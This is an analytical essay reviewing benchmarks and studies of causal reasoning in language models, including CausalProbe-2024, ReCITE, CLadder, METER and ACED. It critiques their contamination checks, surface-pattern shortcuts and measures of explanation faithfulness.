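Chi and colleagues checked 260 of the hard questions by having three volunteers answer each one. A question passed if at least two of them chose the expected answer, and 232 (89%) did. That figure may be somewhat high, because the researchers had selected volunteers who agreed with the expected answers on at least 80% of an earlier sample. Claude 3 Opus scored 73.3% on the questions that passed and 69.2% on the whole hard version, a difference within the margin of error. Even 73.3% is well below its score on e-CARE, so faulty questions probably aren't the main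 reason for the drop.

The selection test supports Chi and colleagues better. All 17 candidates answered the same 20 hard questions, and their published scores average 87%. People had scored 92% on e-CARE. If the 20 questions are typical, people lose about 5 points on the hard version, while Claude 3 Opus loses 17. The hard version therefore seems harder for models than for people, though 20 questions is a small sample.

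But that doesn't show that freshness made it harder. The invented false options could fool a model however old the article was, and the background passage gives the model information it would otherwise have to remember. Researchers could test this by using the same process to write questions about news from 2019. If models did just as badly on those, freshness would not be the reason.

In the multiple-answer version, all four models struggled to pick exactly the right set of options. When Chi and colleagues allowed a model to miss correct options as long as it picked no wrong ones, GPT-3.5 got about 75% and Claude 3 Opus about 85%. They find it encouraging that models rarely accept a false cause. But most questions had two or three correct options out of four, so a model that picked one at random would be right half to three quarters of the time.

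Chi and colleagues also tried to improve the models' answers with a method called G²-Reasoner, which looks up general facts and reminds the model of its goal. The gains on the new questions were at most 3 points. Their collection of facts was only about 16 megabytes, so the result is weak evidence about what a larger collection could do.

### A freshness check that points the wrong way

Besides the dates, Chi and colleagues offer a statistical check that the models hadn't seen the new text. They use Min-K% Prob, a method that Shi and colleagues had developed to detect training data. The idea is that unfamiliar text usually contains a few words that surprise the model, while text from its training data contains fewer. For each token in a text, the method finds the probability that the model would have given it, based on the tokens before it. It then keeps only the k% of tokens with the lowest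 probabilities and averages their logarithms:

Min-K% Prob(x) = (1/n) × Σ log p(xᵢ | x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁)

The sum covers the n tokens that the method keeps. Suppose a text has ten tokens and k is 20, so the method keeps two. If their probabilities are 0.01 and 0.001, the average logarithm is about −5.8. If they are 0.2 and 0.1, it is about −2.0. The higher value suggests that the model has seen the text.

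Chi and colleagues report the same quantity without the minus sign, as an average *negative* log-likelihood, so a low value now suggests that the model has seen the text. Their table says the opposite, that a smaller value means fresher text. These are the values for Llama 3 8B with k set to 20:

| Benchmark | Average negative log-likelihood | Rough probability of a kept token |
|---|---|---|
| e-CARE | 12.98 | 1 in 430,000 |
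| COPA | 12.21 | 1 in 200,000 |
| CausalNet | 9.45 | 1 in 13,000 |
| CausalProbe-2024, hard | 7.77 | 1 in 2,400 |
| CausalProbe-2024, easy | 7.29 | 1 in 1,500 |

By the method's definition, the new questions look the most familiar to the model and e-CARE the least. The confusion may have come from the original paper, where Shi and colleagues use ordinary logarithms in the main formula but negative logarithms in the step-by-step procedure. The appendix by Chi and colleagues combines the formula from one with the decision rule from the other.

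Llama 3's training data ended in March 2023 and the articles appeared in 2024, so the corrected reading doesn't mean that the model had seen them. The method was more likely measuring how predictable the writing is. ChatGPT models wrote CausalNet and the CausalProbe-2024 questions, and text from one language model tends to be predictable to another. COPA and e-CARE consist of short sentences written by people, which give a model little context for guessing the next word.

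*Pretraining Data Detection for Large Language Models* (2024) points out that Min-K% Prob tends to mistake unseen text made up of common words for training data. The method isn't very accurate in general either. Shi and colleagues report an average AUROC of 0.72, where guessing would give 0.5, and find that short texts are harder to classify. *Detecting Pretraining Data in Large Language Models from a Free-Energy Perspective* (2026) reports lower averages for the method, from 56 to 62, apparently also AUROC but in percent.

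The publication dates are therefore the only good evidence that the text was new to the models. Chi and colleagues also accept that a model may have read about similar events. An article about a flood in 2024 has much in common with one about a flood in 2019.

### Finding causes in a text the model can read

Recall should matter less if the model is given the full text. *Can Large Language Models Infer Causal Relationships from Real-World Text?* (Saklad, Chadha and colleagues, 2025) presents ReCITE, a benchmark of 292 academic papers. Each paper contains a causal diagram drawn by its authors, with arrows from causes to effects. The researchers removed the diagram and direct references to it, then asked models to reconstruct it from the text. A typical diagram has 25 factors and 37 arrows, and the model was told only how many factors to include.

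A model judge compared each reconstruction with the original diagram and with the text. Claude Opus 4.5 had the highest average F1 of the ten models (0.535), followed by GPT-5.2 (0.510) and Gemini 3 Pro (0.501). Llama 3.1 8B had the lowest (0.295).

One paper is about farming families in China's Qinba Mountains. According to the text, land and climate are fundamental conditions for agriculture, and the paper's diagram has arrows from rainfall, sunshine and farmland to total grain output. DeepSeek-R1 mentioned rainfall in its reasoning but left both rainfall and sunshine out of its own diagram. It included farmland but connected it to cash crops instead of grain. An economist who tried the same paper found all three causes.

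Every model's F1 score was about half as high on the papers that explicitly mentioned the smallest share of factors as on those that mentioned the largest. Saklad and colleagues take this as a sign that models struggle to infer causes that a text doesn't state.

However, their measure of openness checks whether the text mentions each factor, not whether it states that one factor causes another. If a paper never mentions rainfall, no reader could know that the authors put it in their diagram. Part of the drop therefore comes from missing information. To isolate causal reasoning, a researcher would need texts that mention every factor but differ in how clearly they state the causal links.

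Saklad and colleagues also gave the models the names of all the factors, so they only had to draw the arrows. They report that this barely helped, raising Claude Opus 4.5's F1 only from 0.535 to 0.551. But the first score covers both factors and arrows and gives credit for anything the text supports, while the second covers only arrows that match the diagram. Their appendix has a stricter measure that also counts only arrows that match the diagram, and Claude Opus 4.5 scored 0.297 on it without the names. By that comparison, the names nearly doubled its score, and much of the difficulty lay in guessing which factors the authors had chosen.

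The errors fit this interpretation. When a model connected the right two factors, it almost never reversed the arrow. The text gave some support to 85% to 90% of the arrows models drew, but only 17% to 33% were in the original diagram. Many of the rest may be reasonable causal claims missing from the diagram, so a low F1 partly reflects the use of a single reference, as it does in WikiWhy.

ReCITE also allows a comparison between older and newer texts within one benchmark, which CausalProbe-2024 does not. Saklad and colleagues compared three models' scores on papers from before and after each model's training cutoff. Llama 3.1 8B scored 0.288 on the older papers and 0.339 on the newer ones, and DeepSeek-R1 scored 0.459 and 0.476. Qwen 2.5 32B did worse on the newer papers, scoring 0.388 on the older ones and 0.342 on the newer ones. None of these differences is statistically significant.

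There is thus no sign that having read a paper in training helped, though the test could easily have missed a small effect. No model had more than 35 papers that were new to it, which gives a margin of error of about 0.06 for Llama. The comparison also left out the strongest models.

Wikipedia is a greater risk than these papers because many websites copy its articles. Shi and colleagues found that a text is easier to detect the more often it appears in the training data, which suggests that the model remembers it better. WikiWhy's causes are also in the text of the articles, whereas ReCITE's diagrams were images, so a model trained on the text of a paper would not have read the answer.

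## Does a correct explanation show that a model reasons causally?

WikiWhy's formula requires the cause and the rationale to entail the effect, but statements can entail something without explaining it. Suppose a flagpole casts a 10-meter shadow when the sun is 45 degrees above the horizon. Because light travels in straight lines, the pole must be 10 meters tall. But the shadow doesn't explain the pole's height, which was set by whoever made the pole.

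The philosopher Sylvain Bromberger came up with examples of this kind in the 1960s. They became a standard objection to Carl Hempel's theory that explaining an event means deducing it from laws and particular facts. The deduction works in both directions, since the same equation gives the pole from the shadow or the shadow from the pole:

height = length of shadow × tan(angle of the sun)

Causation works in only one direction. WikiWhy avoids the simplest version of this problem because each item labels one event as the cause, but the problem can return in the rationale. For example, someone could explain Turkey's lost working days by saying that regions with coal power lose more working days. Together with the labeled cause, this statement implies the effect. But the statement would be just as true if coal weren't the reason and those regions happened to have more dangerous factories.

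James Woodward and other philosophers have proposed that a causal explanation should show what would change if someone changed the cause. Making the pole taller lengthens the shadow, but lengthening the shadow (by waiting until evening, for instance) doesn't change the pole. On this view, called interventionism, a good rationale identifies other changes that would break the link between cause and effect. For example, "Lack of funds delayed the subway" implies that more money would have prevented the delay. The rationale "Contractors need to be compensated" implies that the delay could also have been avoided if contractors had worked for free.

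One objection to Woodward's account is that it is circular, because changing something is itself a way of causing something. He accepts that he hasn't defined causation in simpler terms, but his account still gives researchers a useful question to ask.

Backup causes are a harder problem. In Arunkumar V's housing case, the family's assets were a real reason for the refusal, but reducing them would not have changed the decision because the family also owned a home. An interventionist can reply that the assets would matter if the family did not own a home, so we have to specify which other facts are held fixed when we ask the question.

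### Three kinds of causal question

The computer scientist Judea Pearl divides causal questions into three levels, which he calls the ladder of causation. Here they are for the Turkish coal item, where X is the use of coal power and Y is the number of working days lost:

| Level | Question | Notation |
|---|---|---|
| Association | Do regions that burn more coal lose more working days? | P(Y = y given X = x) |
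| Intervention | How many days would Turkey lose next year if it closed its coal power stations? | P(Yₓ = y) |
| Counterfactual | Turkey burned coal in 2019 and lost 1.4 million days. How many would it have lost that year without coal? | P(Yₓ′ = y′ given X = x and Y = y) |

Yₓ is the value that Y would have if someone set X to x. This can differ from the value Y has when X happens to be x. For example, if coal regions also have dangerous factories, they will lose more working days than other regions, but closing the power stations will save only the days lost to pollution.

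The counterfactual question is about one particular year, so the answer must keep everything about 2019 that coal didn't affect, such as a bad flu season. *Causal Evaluation of Language Models* (2024) adds a level below association, for discovering which things are causally connected.

WikiWhy doesn't include any of these questions. If a model explains the lost working days well, a reader could use the explanation to work out what closing the power stations would do, but the benchmark doesn't test whether the model could work it out too.

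### Do models only repeat causal facts?

The best-known skeptical argument comes from Zečević, Willig and colleagues (2023), in *Causal Parrots*. It has four premises:

1. Observing a system without interfering can't settle what an intervention would do, unless one also assumes something about the causes. This is a mathematical theorem.
2. Text contains statements about causes, which people wrote after studying the world.
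3. A model trained on text learns which of these statements go with which questions.
4. When a model answers a causal question correctly, it does so only because the fact was in its training text and repeating it was the best way to reduce errors in training.

Zečević and colleagues conclude that language models recite causal knowledge and are not themselves causal. One of their examples is that air gets colder at higher altitudes. A scientist can learn this by measuring temperatures in many places and analyzing the numbers, while a model can get it from Wikipedia text. They argue that only the scientist's way of learning amounts to understanding.

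The argument depends mostly on the fourth premise, which is a conjecture. To prove it, they would have to identify where the causal facts in the training text came from and show that repeating them minimizes training error. They call this "infeasible or at least fiendishly difficult". In their abstract, they state more confidently that language models "cannot be causal".

Their own definition also undermines their argument. They call a model causal with respect to a question if it can answer with the right fact about an intervention, wherever that fact came from. A model that has memorized the right answer therefore counts as causal for that question. The interesting issue is whether it can answer questions that nobody has answered in writing.

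Zečević and colleagues tested this with 20 questions such as "If A causes B and B causes C, does A cause C?" GPT-3 got 45% right, Aleph Alpha's Luminous got 50%, and Meta's OPT got 20%. Always answering "yes" would have scored 75%. GPT-4 got all 20 right, but an earlier version of the paper was already public when OpenAI trained the model, so its training data may have included the questions.

In another experiment, some of the chains connected made-up things called Quab, Blaong and Wahrg. GPT-4 answered all six questions about these chains correctly, although no encyclopedia states what causes a Quab. Someone who argues that GPT-4 had instead memorized the general rule that causes form chains gives up most of the original claim, because applying a general rule to a new case is a large part of what people mean by reasoning.

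People also learn most causes from testimony. Few people who know that smoking causes cancer have studied patients, and WikiWhy's workers learned about the Second Avenue subway by reading about it. If knowledge from reading doesn't count as understanding, then most human causal knowledge doesn't either. A skeptic can answer that people connect what they read with their experience of acting on things. Someone who reads that a copper block burnt Tom's fingers has probably touched something hot. This is a real difference, but it doesn't show that a model can't use what it has read to predict what would happen in a new case.

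Zhang, Bauer and colleagues were less skeptical in *Understanding Causality with Large Language Models*, also published in 2023. They thought models could use existing causal knowledge to answer questions much as a group of experts would, but could not yet discover new causes or make high-stakes decisions precisely enough.

Emre Kıcıman and colleagues were more favorable, finding that GPT models did very well on counterfactual questions and better than earlier methods, according to a survey by Zhao, Yan and Hu (2026), *Contextual Causality with Large Language Models*. But Zhao and colleagues point out that the test was simple. Each question typically gave one premise and asked what would have happened if it hadn't been true. Working out what would have happened if a man hadn't dropped a glass, for example, requires little more than knowing that dropped glasses break.

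### Does predicting the next word rule out causal reasoning?

Chi and colleagues, who built CausalProbe-2024, make a different argument, based on how models learn:

1. Training teaches a model to predict each word from the words before it.
2. The order of words in a text often differs from the order of causes and effects. A sentence can mention a child learning programming at home before it mentions the rain that closed the school.
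3. A model trained this way therefore learns which words follow which, and not what causes what.
4. It can reuse causal statements that were common in its training text, but it will struggle when the situation or the wording is unfamiliar.

The second premise is clearly true. The training experiment with Llama 2 described earlier supports part of the third, since that model treated the order of mention as a sign of causation. But Chi and colleagues weaken the third premise considerably by conceding that a model encounters the same facts in many wordings and may therefore infer the right causal relations even in some complex cases.

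Another mistake in the argument is to infer how a model works from what it has to produce. Suppose a text gives the height of a flagpole and the angle of the sun, and the next word is the length of the shadow. A model that predicts this word correctly for every height and angle must be doing something equivalent to trigonometry, even though its only task is to predict a word. Much text also reports interventions, for example "we closed the valve and the pressure rose". Knowing what interventions do helps a model predict how such sentences end. These reports are also a problem for the causal parrots argument, because they contain more than passive observations.

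None of this proves that training produces causal reasoning, since a simple shortcut may reduce errors nearly as well. In *CauSim* (2026), Astorga, Kriz and van der Schaar report an experiment that helps separate the effects of the training objective from those of the training text. They had GPT-5 write small causal systems as computer programs. Each system had up to ten variables with meaningless four-letter names, and a rule for how each variable depended on the others. A model read the program and had to work out what would happen if someone set a variable to a new value, or what would have happened in an observed case if a variable had been different. Running the program gave the correct answer.

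Astorga and colleagues then had a small model, Qwen2.5-3B, attempt many such questions, and trained it further on its own correct solutions, still by next-word prediction. Its accuracy rose from 14.7% to 39.2% on new nonsense systems, and from 18.3% to 31.1% on systems with medical variables, which it hadn't trained on. Llama 3.2 3B improved by a similar amount on the nonsense systems. The training objective can't have been what limited these models, because different text improved them under the same objective. But they may have become better at tracing programs in general, which is only one part of causal reasoning.

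GPT-5.5 scored 44.7% on the nonsense systems and 60.9% on the medical ones. In training, a model had to get every variable in a system right, and the test seems to have used the same rule, so a model could score low even if it got most variables right. For example, if GPT-5.5 had an independent 85% chance of getting each variable right, it would average about 46% across systems of one to ten variables. A model that could run the program would get nearly everything right.

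The type of question made almost no difference. On the nonsense systems, GPT-5.5 answered 45.0% of the intervention questions and 44.4% of the counterfactual ones correctly. The number of variables mattered far more. Before any extra training, Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy on counterfactual questions fell from 88% with one variable to 5% with ten. The difficulty here seems to be keeping track of many steps rather than imagining that something had been different.

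### Passages whose causes a model can't guess

The 2026 benchmark *METER* has 4,145 passages, some of them from WikiWhy. Each passage has a question at each of three levels, with five answer options per question. In its example, a man's blocked heart artery goes untreated for four hours while the damage to his heart muscle grows. The first question is what caused the reduced blood flow, the second is what would happen if doctors opened the artery, and the third is whether there would have been less damage if they had noticed the blockage earlier.

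The researchers tried to exclude pairs that a model could recognize from memory. They showed the cause and effect to Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-5 and a large Qwen3 model without the passage, and kept a pair only if all three saw no inherent causal link. These are some of the results without examples in the prompt:

| | Finding the cause | Intervention | Counterfactual |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 93% | 82% | 72% |
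| Gemini 3 Pro | 94% | 82% | 73% |
| GPT-4o | 88% | 78% | 67% |
| Qwen3-4B | 87% | 53% | 43% |
| People | 96% | 93% | 91% |

The scores for finding the cause are evidence against the strong claim that models can only repeat causal facts. Leading models didn't recognize these causal links without the passage, and even a small model usually found them with it. But the passage often states the cause with words such as "because", so this question mostly tests reading comprehension.

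The best models lost about 20 points between the first and third questions, while people lost 5. *METER* attributes this to the level of causal reasoning each question requires. But in the experiment by Astorga and colleagues, where the program stated every rule, GPT-5.5 showed no such drop between interventions and counterfactuals. A passage usually leaves some rules unstated, so a model has to fill them in.

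The filter makes this harder. If GPT-5 treats two events as unrelated, it will tend to predict that changing one has no effect on the other, and it must then rely on the passage over its prior knowledge. The errors are consistent with this. About half of Gemini 3 Flash's wrong counterfactual answers were options that the passage neither stated nor supported, and another quarter contradicted the passage or the question. Pointing out the relevant sentences to a model raised its accuracy by 3 to 5 points at each level, so failing to find the evidence explains only a small part of the gap.

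### Tests generated from formal rules

A test can also use invented rules about what causes what. CLadder, released in 2023, has more than 10,000 questions at Pearl's three levels. *Causality for Natural Language Processing* (2025) describes how software calculates each answer from a causal diagram and then turns the problem into a short story. The story tells the model which things affect which and gives some probabilities, and the model answers "yes" or "no".

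*Can Large Language Models Infer Causation from Correlation?* (2023) introduced Corr2Cause, a larger test with more than 200,000 items, to measure whether models can tell when a correlation justifies a causal claim. Suppose that A and B are unrelated but both are correlated with C, and that no hidden factor is involved. The only explanation is that A and B both cause C. If C caused either of them, or if the three formed a chain, A and B would be correlated too. Remembering real causes doesn't help a model here, because the variables are only letters.

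Early models did poorly on Corr2Cause. In *Prompting Strategies for Enabling Large Language Models to Infer Causation from Correlation*, Sgouritsa, Aglietti and colleagues (2024) got better results by breaking the problem into fixed questions, each matching one step of a standard algorithm for finding causes. This helped all five models they tested, and the improvement remained when they renamed the variables or reworded the claims. The models could therefore carry out the steps when given them, but this doesn't show that they could choose the steps themselves.

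Scores on CLadder have risen a great deal since 2023, but Clarke, Karn and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Causal Reasoning in LLMs*, argue that this says little about causal reasoning. They used the CLadder software to produce 9,866 new questions. They then trained a random forest, a simple program that combines many small decision rules, on surface features of similar questions. These included the length of the question, the first two probabilities, and whether words such as "increase" appeared. The random forest did not use the causal diagram:

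| | All questions | Counterfactuals with fixed rules |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 55.5% | 52.1% |
| GPT-4 | 71.0% | 67.1% |
| GPT-5.5, answering directly | 81.4% | 70.1% |
| GPT-5.5, reasoning first | 94.7% | 94.0% |
| Random forest | 86.8% | 48.6% |

The random forest succeeded because the software leaves patterns in its questions. Clarke and colleagues found several:

- **The first two numbers:** many questions ask whether doing something would increase the chance of a result, and comparing the first two probabilities is enough to answer them.
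- **The story:** in the easy version of the test, an effect goes in the same direction every time a story appears, so a model that recognizes the story can ignore the numbers.
- **The diagram:** when two things affect a third but not each other, changing one never changes the other, whatever the probabilities are.
- **The wording:** in one question type, the answer depends only on whether the question contains "not". The software displays a correlation that has no bearing on it.

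The last two patterns lead to answers that are also causally correct, but a model can learn to say "no" in these cases without knowing why. Four open models with little or no earlier exposure to CLadder scored between 52% and 64%. After training on 16,000 labeled examples, all four scored above 94%. Clarke and colleagues think the leading models probably learned the same patterns, because copies of the questions are widespread online.

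They also deleted parts of the questions. Removing the background conditions and the causal diagram lowered the accuracy of five leading models by only 0.6 to 4.2 points. When they removed some or all of the probabilities, which should have made the answers impossible to calculate, the models still scored 11 to 21 points above chance. A model that reasoned formally from the given information would have done worse. But some of these correct answers may have come from common sense, since a model can often guess the direction of an effect from the story's topic.

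Surface patterns could account for much of the overall score, but probably not for the score on counterfactuals with fixed rules and no chance involved. On those questions, the random forest did no better than guessing, while GPT-5.5 got 94% right when it reasoned first and only 70% when it answered directly. The model's training data was the same in both cases, so if it had just memorized patterns, there is no obvious reason for reasoning to add 24 points.

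Clarke and colleagues also ran a similar test, CounterBench, on which every commercial model scored between 49% and 52%, close to guessing. They take this as a sign that success on CLadder doesn't transfer. But the random forest trained on CLadder got 79% on CounterBench, so a model that had learned the same patterns should have done well there. GPT-3.5 also scored about the same as a reasoning version of GPT-5.6 Sol, which is strange. The prompt asked for a one-word answer, and a problem with the prompt or the scoring could have produced such uniform results.

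Generating new questions prevents a model from memorizing the answers, but the model can still learn how the software writes questions. Clarke and colleagues suggest three remedies. Researchers could build software whose only patterns also hold in the real world, though this seems unlikely to work. They could also keep the software and its questions private, or train a simple program on the public questions and report its score next to the models' scores. The last option takes few resources and would have revealed CLadder's weakness in 2023.

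### Does the explanation match what the model does?

An explanation is faithful if it describes what led the model to its answer, whether or not the explanation is correct. A model might answer from surface association and then write a correct explanation that played no part in its choice. A model that relies on a false belief, such as that vitamin C is an amino acid, can give a faithful explanation that is wrong. WikiWhy's human raters judge only correctness.

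A researcher can test whether an explanation is faithful by using it to predict the model's other answers. Suppose a model explains the subway delay by saying that contractors need to be paid. The researcher can describe a city where contractors have agreed to work without pay for ten years, and ask whether a lack of funds would still delay the line. If the model answers "yes" and gives no other reason, such as the cost of steel, its first explanation doesn't describe how it reaches its answers. The same test works for people, whose stated reasons also sometimes don't match their behavior.

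Zečević and colleagues give an example of models that would fail. They showed Luminous and OPT worked answers of the form "Because X causes Y and Y causes Z, X causes Z", and the scores rose to 75% and 80%. But in some of these setups, the two models answered "yes" to nearly everything. They had copied the style of an explanation, but their answers hardly depended on the question. Both models date from 2022, so this is weak evidence about current ones, but it shows that a higher score can be misleading even when the explanations have the right form.

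The deletion experiments by Clarke and colleagues raise the same concern about newer models. If a model explained a CLadder answer by citing the causal diagram, deleting the diagram should make its answers much worse, but the deletion barely changed them. In another experiment, GPT-5.2 answered a question correctly every time until the researchers deleted the word "hard" from "hard-working", after which it was almost always wrong. No sensible explanation of a causal answer would mention that word. However, the researchers scored only the answers, and GPT-5.2 was apparently answering without reasoning first. When a model does reason first, its written steps may have more influence on the answer.

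*METER* uses "faithfulness" differently, to mean whether an answer agrees with the passage. The researchers also estimated how much different parts of the prompt contributed to Qwen3-4B's answers. In the model's early layers, the relevant sentences in the passage contributed less to its answers to intervention and counterfactual questions than to its answers to questions about the cause. If the model cited those sentences as its reason, the explanation would be at least partly unfaithful, but the researchers didn't ask it for explanations.

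*ACED* (Chen, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) compared models' actions with their descriptions of the causes. Each model had to repair a simulated system, such as a greenhouse or a hospital ward, whose output had dropped. The model could run 15 experiments on about 25 controls and then had to recommend a fix and describe the causes. The researchers assigned the controls' causal roles at random, so a model couldn't rely on what it had read about such systems. A scripted procedure that tested the controls most correlated with the output fixed about half the systems.

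GPT-6 Astra did best of the 12 models. It fixed 53% of the systems, and in 43% of all systems it both found a fix and described the causes correctly. GPT-6.1 Sol did both in 32% and Claude Opus 5.5 in 17%. These models had to find causes by experiment, which goes beyond repeating causal facts, though the scripted procedure did almost as well at finding fixes. Part of the difficulty was remembering results, because each model saw only its last result and its own notes. When GPT-6 Astra could see the full history, it did both in 56% of systems, up from 41% in its first run.

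Across all the models, only 55% of the working fixes came with a correct causal account. A model could find a control that worked and still be wrong about which measurements were misleading or which way another control acted. This is good evidence that a model can fix a problem without explaining it correctly. It is weaker evidence that the explanations were unfaithful, because a model that found its fix by trial and error may have described its mistaken beliefs accurately. Chen and colleagues checked the accounts against the true causes but did not test whether the accounts predicted what the model would do next.
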